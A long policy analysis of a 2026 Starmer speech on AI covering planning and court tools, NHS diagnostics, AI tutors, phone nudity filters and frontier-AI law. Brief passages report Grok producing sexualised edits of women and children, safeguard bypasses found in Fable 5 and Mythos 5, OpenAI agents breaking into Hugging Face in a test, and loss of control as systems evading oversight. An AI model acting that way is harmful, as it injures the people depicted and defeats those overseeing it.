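A second tool, PlanAssist, is meant to support the planning decision itself. The housing ministry is paying £8.2 million for it under a contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and Faculty, a British AI company. The tool checks an application against planning policy and constraints such as listed-building status, summarises the site's history and drafts an initial assessment. Testing began in May 2026 in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) set out an aim to cut the time for householder applications from eight weeks to four, and a promise that a planning officer would always be involved in the decision.

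In October, Google DeepMind's *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reported the first result: the tool had cut assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%. Blake (2026) wrote in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* that 12 more councils would get it. The government expects a national roll-out from 2027 if the trials succeed.

The 58% is the top of a range, and it measures the officer's work, which takes up little of the eight weeks. MHCLG Digital's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025) reported that an earlier pilot of planning software, which the ministry did not describe as AI, cut the time for validating and assessing householder applications by 40%, or 35 minutes each in Lambeth. Lambeth's officers must therefore have spent about an hour and a half on each one before the pilot. If PlanAssist took 58% off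 that, it would save about 50 minutes. To save four weeks, councils would also have to start work on applications much sooner, which depends on how many officers they employ and what else those officers have to do.

The potential gain may also be smaller than ministers suggested. They said householder applications were nearly 70% of the total, but official statistics show they made up 49% of decisions in early 2026.

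### Court backlogs at a record

Starmer's claim about the courts is the weakest of the three. *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026), which had the latest official figures when he spoke, showed record backlogs in England and Wales in both the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, and the magistrates' courts, which handle the rest. Both backlogs had grown since mid-2025, when *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025) also reported records. The next figures came out on 25 June, 17 days after the speech.

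| Date | Crown Court open cases | Magistrates' courts open cases |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 78,329 | 361,027 |
| End of December 2025, as first published | 80,203 | 379,437 |
| End of March 2026 | 80,061 | 370,722 |

The apparent improvement in both backlogs in the last row does not account for the Ministry of Justice's revisions to the December figures. Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges* gives the revised Crown Court figure as 80,098, so that backlog fell by 37 cases in three months. The Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) called this the first quarterly fall in three years. The magistrates' court backlog grew by 2% over the same period to the highest level in the comparable series, according to Solicitor News' *Court delays persist despite rise in crown court disposals, new statistics reveal*.

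Nobody involved seems to have credited AI with the Crown Court's small improvement. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, attributed it to record investment, greater efficiency and more sitting days, and said only structural reform could "turn the tide". The Criminal Bar Association, which represents barristers, used the same figures to argue against the government's plan to restrict jury trials. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, was gloomier. In *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all*, it blamed years of underfunding, staff shortages and technology that "fails too often".

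The AI tools that ministers announced that week could not have reduced any backlog by 8 June. The day after Starmer's speech, David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and Lord Chancellor, told the conference that the government would test AI legal assistants in the Crown Court. The Law Gazette reported that the assistants would help lawyers and court staff with routine work such as research and case analysis, after trials in "highly controlled environments". New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* said the technology was "yet to be developed".

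Elsewhere, the ministry was using an AI tool, Justice Transcribe, to record and write up meetings between probation officers and offenders. Computer Weekly quoted Lammy as saying that it had saved 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 meetings, which is about ten minutes a meeting. One officer reported finally having time to look at the person in the room. The tool may well improve the service as well as save time, but it supports probation work, not court hearings. Legal Futures' *Lammy backs LawtechUK for next three years* reported that the ministry was testing transcription in the courts, that some immigration judges were using it to help with their notes, and that magistrates' courts were piloting summaries.

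A tool for scheduling trials has a better chance of reducing the backlog, because better scheduling would let courts hear more cases with the same judges, while quicker paperwork helps only the cases that paperwork is delaying. The government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* said judges were planning to use AI to identify cases that were ready for trial and to group similar hearings. A trial needs a judge, a courtroom, lawyers and witnesses on the same day, and if the defendant pleads guilty that morning the court may lose the slot. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, said AI might eventually predict which cases would collapse in this way, the Law Gazette reported. She described the aim as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". But she was talking about what AI could do in future, and Starmer had said it was happening already.

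### Two tools for doctors

Starmer did not say in 2026 which NHS diagnoses had become faster, but a year earlier he described two tools he had seen. One located clots in the brains of stroke patients, and the other was a stethoscope that used AI to predict health problems. Researchers have tested both kinds of tool in the NHS, with quite different results.

The stroke software, from the Oxford company Brainomix, analyses brain scans and helps doctors decide who needs a thrombectomy, an operation to remove the clot. Brain tissue dies while the clot is in place, so a hospital that cannot operate must quickly transfer the patient to one that can. A 2025 evaluation in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered more than 450,000 stroke patients in England. In the 26 hospitals evaluating the software, the share of patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6%, compared with a rise from 1.6% to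 2.6% in the other hospitals.

This was a better service because more patients received thrombectomy, which can prevent lasting disability. The software probably did not cause the whole difference, since hospitals were not randomly assigned to use it and early adopters may have been improving their stroke care in other ways. But thrombectomy rates are much closer to what patients care about than the time a doctor spends reading a scan.

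Imperial College London tested the AI stethoscope in TRICORDER, a randomised trial across about 200 general practices. Patients examined with it were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in practices without it. But the practices that received the stethoscopes did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall. After a year, about 70% of them had stopped using the device or used it only occasionally, probably because it added a step to already short appointments.

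Starmer's NHS claim is therefore fair for stroke care, where hospitals across England now use AI to read scans. It would be an exaggeration if applied to the NHS as a whole.

### AI tutors for 450,000 pupils

Starmer presented the tutors as the next step after these existing benefits, and as a way to narrow the attainment gap between poorer pupils and the rest. More than two million pupils in England receive free school meals. The 450,000 due to get a tutor are in years 9 to 11, aged roughly 13 to 16. The Department for Education chose this group when it announced the plan in January 2026. The department intended to develop the tools with teachers and make them available to schools by the end of 2027.

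The reasoning behind the plan is sound. One-to-one tutoring is one of the better-proven ways to help a pupil catch up, but it is expensive, and wealthier families buy more of it. The government's subsidy for tutoring in schools ended in 2024. An AI tutor that costs little for each extra pupil could give some of the same help to children whose parents cannot pay.

In the most relevant British trial, in 2025, Google DeepMind and Eedi, which runs an online mathematics platform, tested an AI tutor on 165 pupils in five secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model helped by text chat. A human supervisor read each of the model's messages before the pupil saw it and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. Pupils helped by the model then solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those helped by a human alone.

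The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the two companies that ran the trial had an interest in the outcome. The trial also tested a supervised tutor, with a person approving every message. Paying for that supervision for 450,000 pupils would remove much of the cost advantage, so the government needs to know how well a tutor works without it. The trial also measured only how pupils did on the next problem, while the attainment gap appears in exams months or years later.

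AI has also saved teachers time. In a trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time planning lessons, saving about 25 minutes a week. Independent reviewers compared a sample of the lessons and found no difference in quality. Pupils benefit only if teachers spend the saved time on teaching.

Teachers who object to AI tutors mostly worry about pupils' motivation or would rather the government spent the money on teaching assistants or human tutors. A pupil who has fallen behind often needs an adult who notices when they give up, and a chatbot is easy to close. Pupils can also use AI to get answers without thinking, and some have no quiet place to study or no device of their own.

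Ministers reply that the tools will supplement teachers, not replace them. Starmer argued in 2025 that AI would let teachers personalise lessons and would make them "more human" by freeing time for pupils. This addresses the fear of replacement better than the concern about motivation. A pupil who uses the tutor in a supervised class will probably persist longer than one told to log in at home. The department could test that difference cheaply before 2027, and it may matter more than the tutor's underlying model.

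### Old systems and scattered pilots

The stethoscope trial showed that a working tool can still make little difference once an organisation has to fit it into its routine. Parliament's spending watchdogs have found the same difficulty across government. The National Audit Office reported in March 2024 that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed were using AI, typically for one or two purposes. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that follows up the office's work, examined the obstacles in a March 2025 report.

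The first problem was old technology. The committee reported that 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no funding for repairs. Such systems often store data in ways that newer software cannot easily read, so a department may have to replace them before an AI tool can do much. Replacing them is slow and costly. This obstacle would help explain why the Ministry of Justice's clearest success was with transcription, which uses new recordings and needs little from old records.

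The MPs also found that government had no systematic way to gather and share what departments learned from their pilots, and had few examples of successful large-scale AI use. Extract compares well because its developers published an evaluation that includes the failures, then offered one tool to every council instead of leaving each to buy its own. Councils may still not adopt it. MHCLG Digital reported in 2025 that only 17% of planning authorities thought they had the skills to identify the right digital tools, and that procurement was a significant hurdle.

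Poor data was the committee's other main concern, and planning is an example. In November 2026, five months after Starmer said AI was speeding up planning decisions, MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) said England had "no consistent, trusted foundation of planning application data". Applicants enter information in different formats, officers chase missing details, and each council stores the results differently. The ministry was consulting on the first mandatory standard. Until councils adopt one, they will keep creating inconsistent records, even as Extract helps them tidy up old ones.

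## Safety: Grok, children's phones and what was left out

Starmer promised to keep the guardrails on AI without saying what they were. Both of his examples concerned sexual images: the government's dispute over the chatbot Grok at the start of the year, and a new demand that phones block nude pictures for children. He did not mention the dangers of frontier models, the most capable at the time, although Anthropic released one the next day.

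### Grok in January

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and users of his social network X can prompt it in public posts. Around Christmas 2025, X made it easier to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Users replied to women's pictures by telling Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the edited pictures in the same conversation, where the women and their followers could see them. Some of the pictures showed children.

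Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X and xAI on 5 January. Four days later X began letting only paying subscribers request images in posts, and Downing Street said this only made unlawful images "a premium service". On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Kendall told MPs the same day that she would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent. On 14 January X announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

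"We took them on" is a fair summary of those ten days. The government publicly rejected a half-measure, and X went further within a week. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world". But Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day X backed down, so nobody can say how much of the change Britain caused. Weeks later, reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people.

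Starmer's promise to act "with the same decisiveness" in future is less reassuring than he meant it to be. Parliament had created the offence the previous summer, but ministers had still not brought it into force when the women on X needed it. The government had also announced in December 2025 that it would ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, so the scandal mostly sped up what ministers already planned to do.

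The Grok case exposed a gap in the law. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for services where people share content with each other, so a chatbot that makes a picture for one user may fall outside it. Westminster Brief reports that in May a minister told MPs the Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government powers to bring such chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Those powers may matter more in future cases than what X promised in January.

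### What Apple and Google had to do

In the speech, Starmer asked companies to stop children "sending and receiving sexually explicit images". The UK government's official announcement, *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, went further. Phones and tablets would have to make it impossible for a child to take, share or view any nude picture. According to Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety*, a minister told the Commons that day that this covered the camera, messaging apps, search and file sharing. The plan would put a filter inside the camera to stop children taking nude pictures of themselves, which a rule about sending would still allow them to do.

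Apple and Google had three months to act, or the government would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for executives. The demand covered phones that people already owned as well as new ones.

The case for the plan is that abusers now get many of their pictures from children themselves. In 2024, 91% of reports of online child sexual abuse contained material that children had produced, often because somebody had groomed or threatened them. If the camera blocks the picture, a blackmailer has nothing to use. The National Crime Agency (2026) supported the plan as one of six changes it had called for in May. However, the plan would have done little about Grok, because the culprits in that case used a company's servers to alter photographs of clothed people.

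Starmer also had political reasons to hurry. *Scanning the Screen*, by privacyx, says that when the Home Office minister Jess Phillips resigned in May, she cited his indecision on this issue as one of her reasons. It adds that many media reports said he was pressing ahead quickly before the Makerfield by-election.

### How a phone recognises a nude picture

The detection software is a small AI model trained on many labelled pictures. It scores each new picture for how likely it is to show nudity. If the score passes a threshold, the phone can warn the user, blur the picture or refuse to show it. All of this can happen on the phone, so the picture does not have to go to Apple, Google or the police.

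Apple already had such a system, called Communication Safety. The Stack explains that it detects nudity in Apple's own apps, such as Messages and FaceTime, and warns children before they view or send a picture. The government complained that it did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps. Many existing filters also blurred pictures instead of blocking them, and were switched off by default.

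There also has to be a way to check whether the phone's user is a child. Apple had recently introduced age checks in Britain and turned on its safety features for anyone it had not confirmed as over 18. Companies usually check age with an identity document, a bank card or an estimate from a selfie. Selfie estimates are least useful for people close to 18, the cutoff the government wants, so a cautious company will ask many young adults for documents as well.

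### The objections

Privacy campaigners object first to the scanning itself, because once every phone contains software that inspects pictures, a later government could require it to look for something else or to report what it finds. Ministers reply that the device would "simply block harmful content" and that companies must not collect any data. That is a good answer to the fear of surveillance today, but it would be stronger if the eventual law banned reporting outright, because a future minister would then have to go back to Parliament to change it.

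The same worry is stronger for messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. A phone can check a picture before encrypting it or after decrypting it, which leaves the encryption intact. But critics object that people use encrypted apps because they expect nothing else to examine their messages. The checks would also be harder to run in WhatsApp than in Messages, which Apple controls, because Apple would need either WhatsApp's cooperation or a way to inspect whatever appears on the screen.

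The filter would also block some innocent pictures. If five million children each took or saw 50 pictures a day, and the filter wrongly blocked one innocent picture in a thousand, it would make 250,000 mistakes a day. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a small error rate can still produce many mistakes. A teenager might be unable to send a doctor a photograph of a rash, for example. Makers could raise the threshold to avoid such errors, but the filter would then let through more of the pictures it is meant to stop. No setting makes nude images "impossible", the word the government kept using. Mistakes are more acceptable in a filter that only blocks pictures than in one that reports them, because a wrong report to the police could be a disaster, while a wrongly blocked beach photograph is a nuisance.

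*UK children’s phones could soon scan and block nude pictures* (Euro Weekly News, 2026) reported campaigners' warnings that the plan could push adults towards wider age checks. Such checks are part of how the plan works, because a phone that blocks by default treats everybody as a child until they show otherwise. Most people could probably prove their age once and forget about it, but this would be harder for adults without documents and for families who share a tablet.

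Companies complained mainly about the timetable. The trade body techUK accepted that the technology existed but told The Stack that three months was "unfair". Malwarebytes' *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026) described the demand as an order to build something that did not exist, without collecting data, under threat of prosecution. Ministers pointed to SafeToNet, a British firm whose HarmBlock software blocks nudity in the camera and in live video. SafeToNet supports the policy and has a commercial interest in it, but HarmBlock is still evidence that a phone can block nude images. It doesn't prove that Apple and Google could add this in three months to every phone and tablet already in use.

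Child-protection charities were strongly in favour. Barnardo's added the condition that children who share pictures need support and should not be criminalised, which the debate about technology tends to overlook.

### What happened in September

The three months ran out on 8 September. By then Burnham was prime minister and responsibility had moved to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, she told MPs that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments". She said they had developed operating system changes that would make it harder for children to share nude pictures, and had made progress on blocking instead of blurring. She did not say which company had offered what, or when users would get it. She called the proposals a step in the right direction but said they did "not meet the scale of this crisis".

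Nandy therefore promised a law requiring protections on devices. She said the government would also require nudity blocking in the apps that children use, which would help with services like WhatsApp that a phone maker does not control. She thanked Kendall and Phillips, both by then on the back benches, for their determination on the issue.

The planned law is at least as demanding as the June announcement. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* set out three principles: the block must cover every feature of the device, it must be on by default, and only an adult who has passed a robust age check can lift it. Burnham said of the companies: "They have moved. But not far enough or fast enough." He also said companies would have to prove that a user was an adult, though in practice adults will have to supply the evidence, such as a passport.

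Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, found that child-safety groups were still supportive and privacy experts still worried about scanning, as in June. Starmer was no longer prime minister, but his successor acted on his threat the day the deadline expired. Nandy gave no date for a bill beyond "as soon as we can", and said ministers would reconsider the need for one if the companies solved the problem first. By early December there was no sign that the government had introduced a bill. The threat of a law had led Apple and Google to do part of what the government wanted, and it may lead them to do more even if no law is passed.

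### The social media ban

Starmer did not mention social media restrictions in the speech, although they were widely expected. *Big tech firms must stop young people circulating nude images* (Sandle and Tabahriti, 2026) cited a report in *The Times* that he was about to ban some platforms for under-16s. *Starmer warns Big Tech as social media ban looms* (Koopman, 2026) described possible curbs on features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling. The government's consultation had closed with more than 100,000 responses.

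By September ministers had announced that social media companies would have to stop serving under-16s, and that games and similar platforms would face limits on livestreaming and on contact from strangers. For 16- and 17-year-olds, autoplay and endlessly personalised feeds would be off by default.

The ban would limit which services children under 16 can join, while the device controls would limit what anyone under 18 can photograph or see in any app. A ban would make it harder for a stranger to find a 14-year-old on a social network, but it would not stop her sending a nude picture to a boy at school. Both policies depend on reliable age checks. If phones confirm their owners' ages, social media companies will probably want to use the result, and adults would then have to prove their age for far more than nude pictures.

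### The missing subject

Starmer did not mention the AI Security Institute, AI that helps attackers break into computer systems, AI that escapes human control, or Labour's promised law on powerful models. The official transcript leaves out party-political passages, but these are unlikely to have covered any of those subjects. Three months later, on 8 September, the next Commons item after Nandy's statement was headed "Artificial Superintelligence" (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026).

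Kendall said a little more that week. At the adoption summit she spoke of "real risks", but discussed only the threat to jobs at any length. She also mentioned an £11 million fund for AI assurance, which means checking that AI tools are reliable. The next day she listed risks to defence and national security, jobs, equality and democracy, and named the AI Security Institute once, among Britain's strengths. She did not propose a law on frontier AI in either speech.

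On 16 June a peer told the House of Lords that the institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and found ways round their safeguards. Some of these could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, the peer said, and Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place, according to Westminster Brief. Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses before releasing the models, but it did not need Britain's permission to release them.

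Starmer may have narrowed the meaning of safety on purpose. Hardly anyone will defend children's right to send nude pictures, whereas rules for frontier developers would fall on companies that ministers were courting. Kendall's list of firms expanding in Britain that week included Anthropic and OpenAI. Any mention of frontier risk would also have raised the question of what had happened to the promised law.

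Starmer most likely left out the risks of frontier AI because he had built the speech out of announcements, and the government had nothing to announce on the subject. The more generous view, that he chose his material for the occasion, has some merit. The opening of a trade conference is an odd place for a threat assessment, and specialists were already testing the models in private. But tact towards the audience cannot be the whole explanation, because he used the same speech to threaten Apple and Google with legislation.

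### The law on powerful models

Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme, the new government said it would seek to legislate. By June 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

In the meantime, they held that existing regulators should deal with AI at the "point of use". The medicines regulator would handle a diagnostic tool, for example, and the financial regulator a lending model. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows that the junior minister Baroness Lloyd gave this answer in October 2025, when a peer asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding powers. A minister repeated it in the Commons in May 2026.

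Regulating AI at the point of use works reasonably well for a hospital or a bank, because the regulator knows who is using the AI and for what. It works badly against a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to find holes in a hospital's computers, because no regulator supervises how criminals use software. Only the developer can add safeguards or hold the model back, and this kind of regulation does not reach the developer. Ritchie concedes that this argument relied on hypothetical abilities in 2024, but thinks it stopped being hypothetical when Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws.

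The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, said the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and called AI companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile". Burges Salmon, the law firm that summarised its report, described an AI bill as still in development, with no announced scope or date for a consultation. The law was in roughly the same position when Starmer spoke.

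Pressure on the government grew over the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of a parliamentary committee then asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

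Ministers then turned to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore using the bill against AI risks, including loss of control, which it defined as autonomous systems evading human oversight. The government would also look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Starmer had mentioned none of this in June.

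Within days the government tabled a new clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The clause is much closer to the manifesto promise than anything Starmer's government produced, although it is an amendment to a bill about something else. It is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning in December that a British AI law could leave the country without access to the newest models.

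The clause would need Parliament's approval, and American companies would have to comply with it. Without such powers, ministers can do little more than ask. In October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no law on frontier AI to enforce this.

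## How the message compares with Starmer's 2025 speeches

In January 2025, in a speech the government published as *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025), Starmer said he understood that people worried when "experts warn about safety risks". He also credited the previous government with founding what is now the AI Security Institute. By June 2026 he no longer mentioned the dangers of powerful AI and said much less about partnership with the industry. He still wanted Britain to build AI quickly and working people to gain from it. The main change was in the role he gave to government, which in 2025 was mostly to help technology companies. In 2026 it would also take risks in backing some of them, buy their products and, if necessary, change the law to control their conduct.

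### What he said in 2025

The January speech launched the Action Plan. Starmer began with the story of Deb Kelly, a prison officer who had a stroke at home. Her doctors used AI to find the clot in her brain. He called AI "the global race of our lives", in which some countries would make breakthroughs and export them while others bought them. He asked "AI maker or AI taker?" and answered that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers". Government's role was mainly to remove obstacles. It would speed up planning permission and grid connections for data centres, and would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". He offered companies at the frontier "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world".

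Two months later, in *PM remarks on the fundamental reform of the British state* (Starmer, 2025), he said that government employed more people than it had in decades and yet was weaker than ever. He blamed a "watchdog state" of regulators and agencies, one of which was holding up 139 homes in Yorkshire because nobody had properly assessed the danger from cricket balls. He wanted "active government" instead. He announced that he would abolish NHS England, the body that ran the health service, and cut businesses' cost of complying with regulation by a quarter. He gave AI only a few lines, calling it "a golden opportunity" within a digital reform that he said could save £45 billion.

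The London Tech Week speech of 9 June 2025 was the friendliest to the industry. The day before, according to Sifted's *Keir Starmer courts tech leaders at exclusive party* (2025), he had shown a group of technology executives around Chequers, his official country house. They included Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. At the conference he promised money for compute, training for millions of workers and the planning tool Extract. He also turned the question from his January speech into a promise that more compute would make Britain "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He then joined Huang on stage. Tech.eu's *UK AI ecosystem “perfect for takeoff” but lacks infrastructure, says Nvidia CEO* (2025) reports Huang's view that British AI was ready for take-off but had no infrastructure of its own.

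On 18 September, during Donald Trump's state visit, he and Starmer signed the Tech Prosperity Deal to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and other technologies. Before the signing, Starmer told business leaders that the relationship combined American capital and entrepreneurial spirit with "British ideas and ingenuity" (Starmer, 2025, *PM's remarks at the State Visit business event*). Afterwards he said the countries were "first partners in science and technology" and would "win this race, together" (Starmer, 2025, *PM's remarks at State Visit press conference*). He put the investment that came with the visit at £250 billion, which included money flowing in both directions. Chatham House puts the amount promised to Britain at £150 billion.

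This was the high point of Starmer's faith in American technology. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, a commentary from the institute where Kendall later defined sovereignty, asked how sovereign infrastructure could be if American companies paid for, designed, built and ran it. Trump said America was committed to giving Britain "a secure and reliable supply" of the best AI hardware and software, according to AJ Bell's *Trump and Starmer sign tech deal to mark 'new era' for relationship*, but nine months later his government cut off Fable 5.

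### The two London Tech Week transcripts

Starmer's two London Tech Week speeches are the easiest to compare because he gave them to similar audiences almost exactly a year apart and they are nearly the same length. The table shows how often some words appear in the official transcripts.

| Word | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32 | 12 |
| Partnership, partnerships | 8 | 1 |
| Mission, mission-driven | 5 | 0 |
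| Working people | 5 | 4 |
| Children | 5 | 8 |
| Defence | 2 | 0 |
| Sovereign | 0 | 2 |
| Safety | 0 | 2 |
| Choose, choice, choices | 0 | 12 |

Some of these differences mean less than they seem to. Starmer seems to have been speaking loosely in 2025, when he kept pairing "AI and tech", whereas in 2026 he often said "technology" or "this revolution" instead. In 2025 he also called his a "mission-driven government", with "mission" as much a brand as an idea, and mentioned his Plan for Change. Both labels were gone a year later, which may show only that Downing Street had changed its slogans.

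The count of zero for "sovereign" in 2025 is misleading because the transcript leaves out Starmer's conversation with Huang. Nvidia's account of the event says he stressed Britain's "sovereign AI ambitions". The company also used the conference to announce a UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum, whose members included BAE Systems and BT, TechInformed reported. Nvidia makes money when governments want their own AI infrastructure, so its summary may partly reflect its marketing, but the word was certainly in use at the conference.

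Counting words can also miss a theme that a speaker expresses in other terms. City AM reported that Starmer "repeatedly stressed" technological sovereignty in 2026, although he said "sovereign" only twice. Its reporter evidently heard the same idea in his hope that companies would "start here, scale here, and stay here".

Starmer also changed what he meant by "safety". In January 2025 he used the word four times, always about the safety of AI technology and the work of testing it. In June 2026 he used it twice, once about protecting people from harm in general and once about children. The word count alone therefore wrongly suggests that he had returned to his earlier concern.

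### What the passages show

Starmer's reduced use of the word "partnership" reflects a real change. In 2025 he told the audience his job was to "create the best possible conditions for you to succeed", and invited them to put their "fingerprints" on policy. Planning reform and faster grid connections can help any company that needs them. In 2026 he still thanked people in the room for shaping his approach and promised good conditions, but he added that government would be "making its own bets". Making bets requires government to choose between companies, and some of its choices will fail. When he said in 2026 that government must be a partner, he went straight on to procurement, so he mainly meant that it should be a customer.

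He also changed how he talked about public fear. In 2025 he admitted that some people were sceptical and worried about their jobs, but told the audience that they had debated this many times and "we need to push past it". He said government's task was to "explain and lead people down this transformative path", treating fear as an obstacle that good examples could remove. In 2026 he presented progress as dependent on the public's consent and said that "tech should adapt to the needs of society". That leaves open the possibility that the public might refuse, though Starmer did not say what he would do if it did.

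Starmer said in January 2025 that AI would make public services more human, but the phrase "more human" does not appear in the transcript of his 2026 speech. In June 2025 he gave the example of a social worker who had told him at a Downing Street reception that AI was slashing her paperwork, so she could concentrate on "the human element" of her work. In most of his examples that year, AI helped a doctor, a teacher or a planning officer who then dealt with the public. The tools he promoted as new in 2026 were an AI tutor and an AI jobs assistant, which pupils and jobseekers would use themselves. It is harder to argue that those make a service more human. Minter Dial's *Is Britain Really an AI Superpower* (2026) says that Starmer framed AI as something that can "make us more human". Dial was in the audience, and Starmer may have departed from his script, but the blog covers several speakers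 from the same morning and Dial could have mixed them up.

The people Starmer wanted AI to reach also changed. In 2025 he introduced himself as a London MP. He talked about Somers Town, a poor part of his constituency where Google had opened a campus next to a school, and said he wanted the children there to look out of their classroom windows and think that this success could belong to them. He also spoke about his own working-class childhood and the security of a family home. In 2026 he said nothing about his own life. He began with a factory in Warrington and described the worry of people outside London that AI would do nothing for them.

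In the 2025 speech, Starmer did not criticise any company. He came closest to making a demand when he recalled challenging technology firms to make poor children want to work for them, and he praised Google for responding. A year later he described how his government had taken on Grok and threatened to legislate against phone makers.

In 2025 Starmer described how AI was changing the war in Ukraine and said he had wanted it "hardwired" into his review of Britain's armed forces. His 2026 speech did not mention AI's role in defence. The omission is surprising in a speech about sovereignty, especially since Kendall had presented sovereignty to a defence institute in April as a matter of national security. At Olympia, Starmer tied sovereignty to British companies and the jobs they might create, which suited an audience of founders and investors.

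### What was already there in 2025

Much of the 2026 argument sounded new but was already in Starmer's January 2025 speech, which outlined the third path. In that speech he criticised the Conservatives for concentrating on safety and leaving everything else to the market. He asked whether the benefits would go to "just those at the top" or to working people everywhere, and said government should not be neutral on the question. In 2026 he presented the same view as a middle course between two more extreme alternatives, which made it sound more moderate.

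Starmer's concern about public opinion also predated the 2026 speech, though his answer to it changed. In June 2025 he called social fear a "far greater challenge" to the adoption of AI than regulation. In January 2025 his government had been less patient with sceptics, complaining in a press release for the Action Plan, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), that Britain had allowed "blockers to control the public discourse".

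The same press release shows that sovereignty was government policy from the start. In it, the government said a new team would "build the UK's sovereign capabilities" and described a planned Nscale site in Essex as the country's largest "sovereign AI data centre", to be ready by 2026. This was the delayed Loughton project from which Microsoft withdrew. Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as technology secretary, made a similar case without using the word "sovereignty". In *Peter Kyle’s speech at London Tech Week 2025* (Kyle, 2025), he said that Britain should not settle for buying new technologies off the shelf and that "we make them here".

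"AI maker" and "sovereign" express related but different ambitions. A maker earns money by selling AI to others, while a sovereign country wants to be able to keep going if others stop selling to it. A country that exports AI but depends on American chips could be a maker without being sovereign. Kendall used both ideas in her RUSI speech in April 2026, where she said that investment in British companies would make the country "an AI maker not just an AI taker". Starmer left the slogan out of his London Tech Week speech six weeks later.

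Starmer had not turned away from American companies either. In 2025 he shared the stage with Nvidia, and in 2026 he told the audience they would hear "in a minute" from AMD, a rival American chipmaker. The headline of *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW* (Dina, 2026) named him third, after two foreign companies. That order was fair, because AMD alone had pledged up to five times as much as he was spending on chips.

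### Why the message changed

Starmer did not explain the change in his speech, so any explanation has to rely on the timing and on what he and his ministers said elsewhere.

The Grok episode is the best documented of them. In February 2026, Daily Sabah's *UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry* quoted Starmer as saying "we won that battle" and that the government now had to do the same "with all AI bots". An official UK government statement on the same plans promised that no platform would get "a free pass". Four months later, speaking to the industry, he used Grok as the precedent for threatening other companies. He clearly believed that confrontation had worked. This explains his warnings to technology companies, but it does not explain why he wanted to buy chips.

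Relations with Washington better explain the emphasis on sovereignty, though the evidence is less direct. The United States suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal after three months. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports that British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials. In January Trump threatened Britain with tariffs over Greenland, and Starmer told parliament "I will not yield", according to AFP's *UK's Starmer says 'will not yield' to Trump pressure over Greenland* (2026). In February he went to the Munich Security Conference to argue that Europe should move from overdependence on the United States to interdependence, according to the UK government's advance announcement, *Prime Minister to warn that Europe must move away from overdependence*. He was talking about defence, but Kendall applied the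 same reasoning to AI in April and credited it to him.

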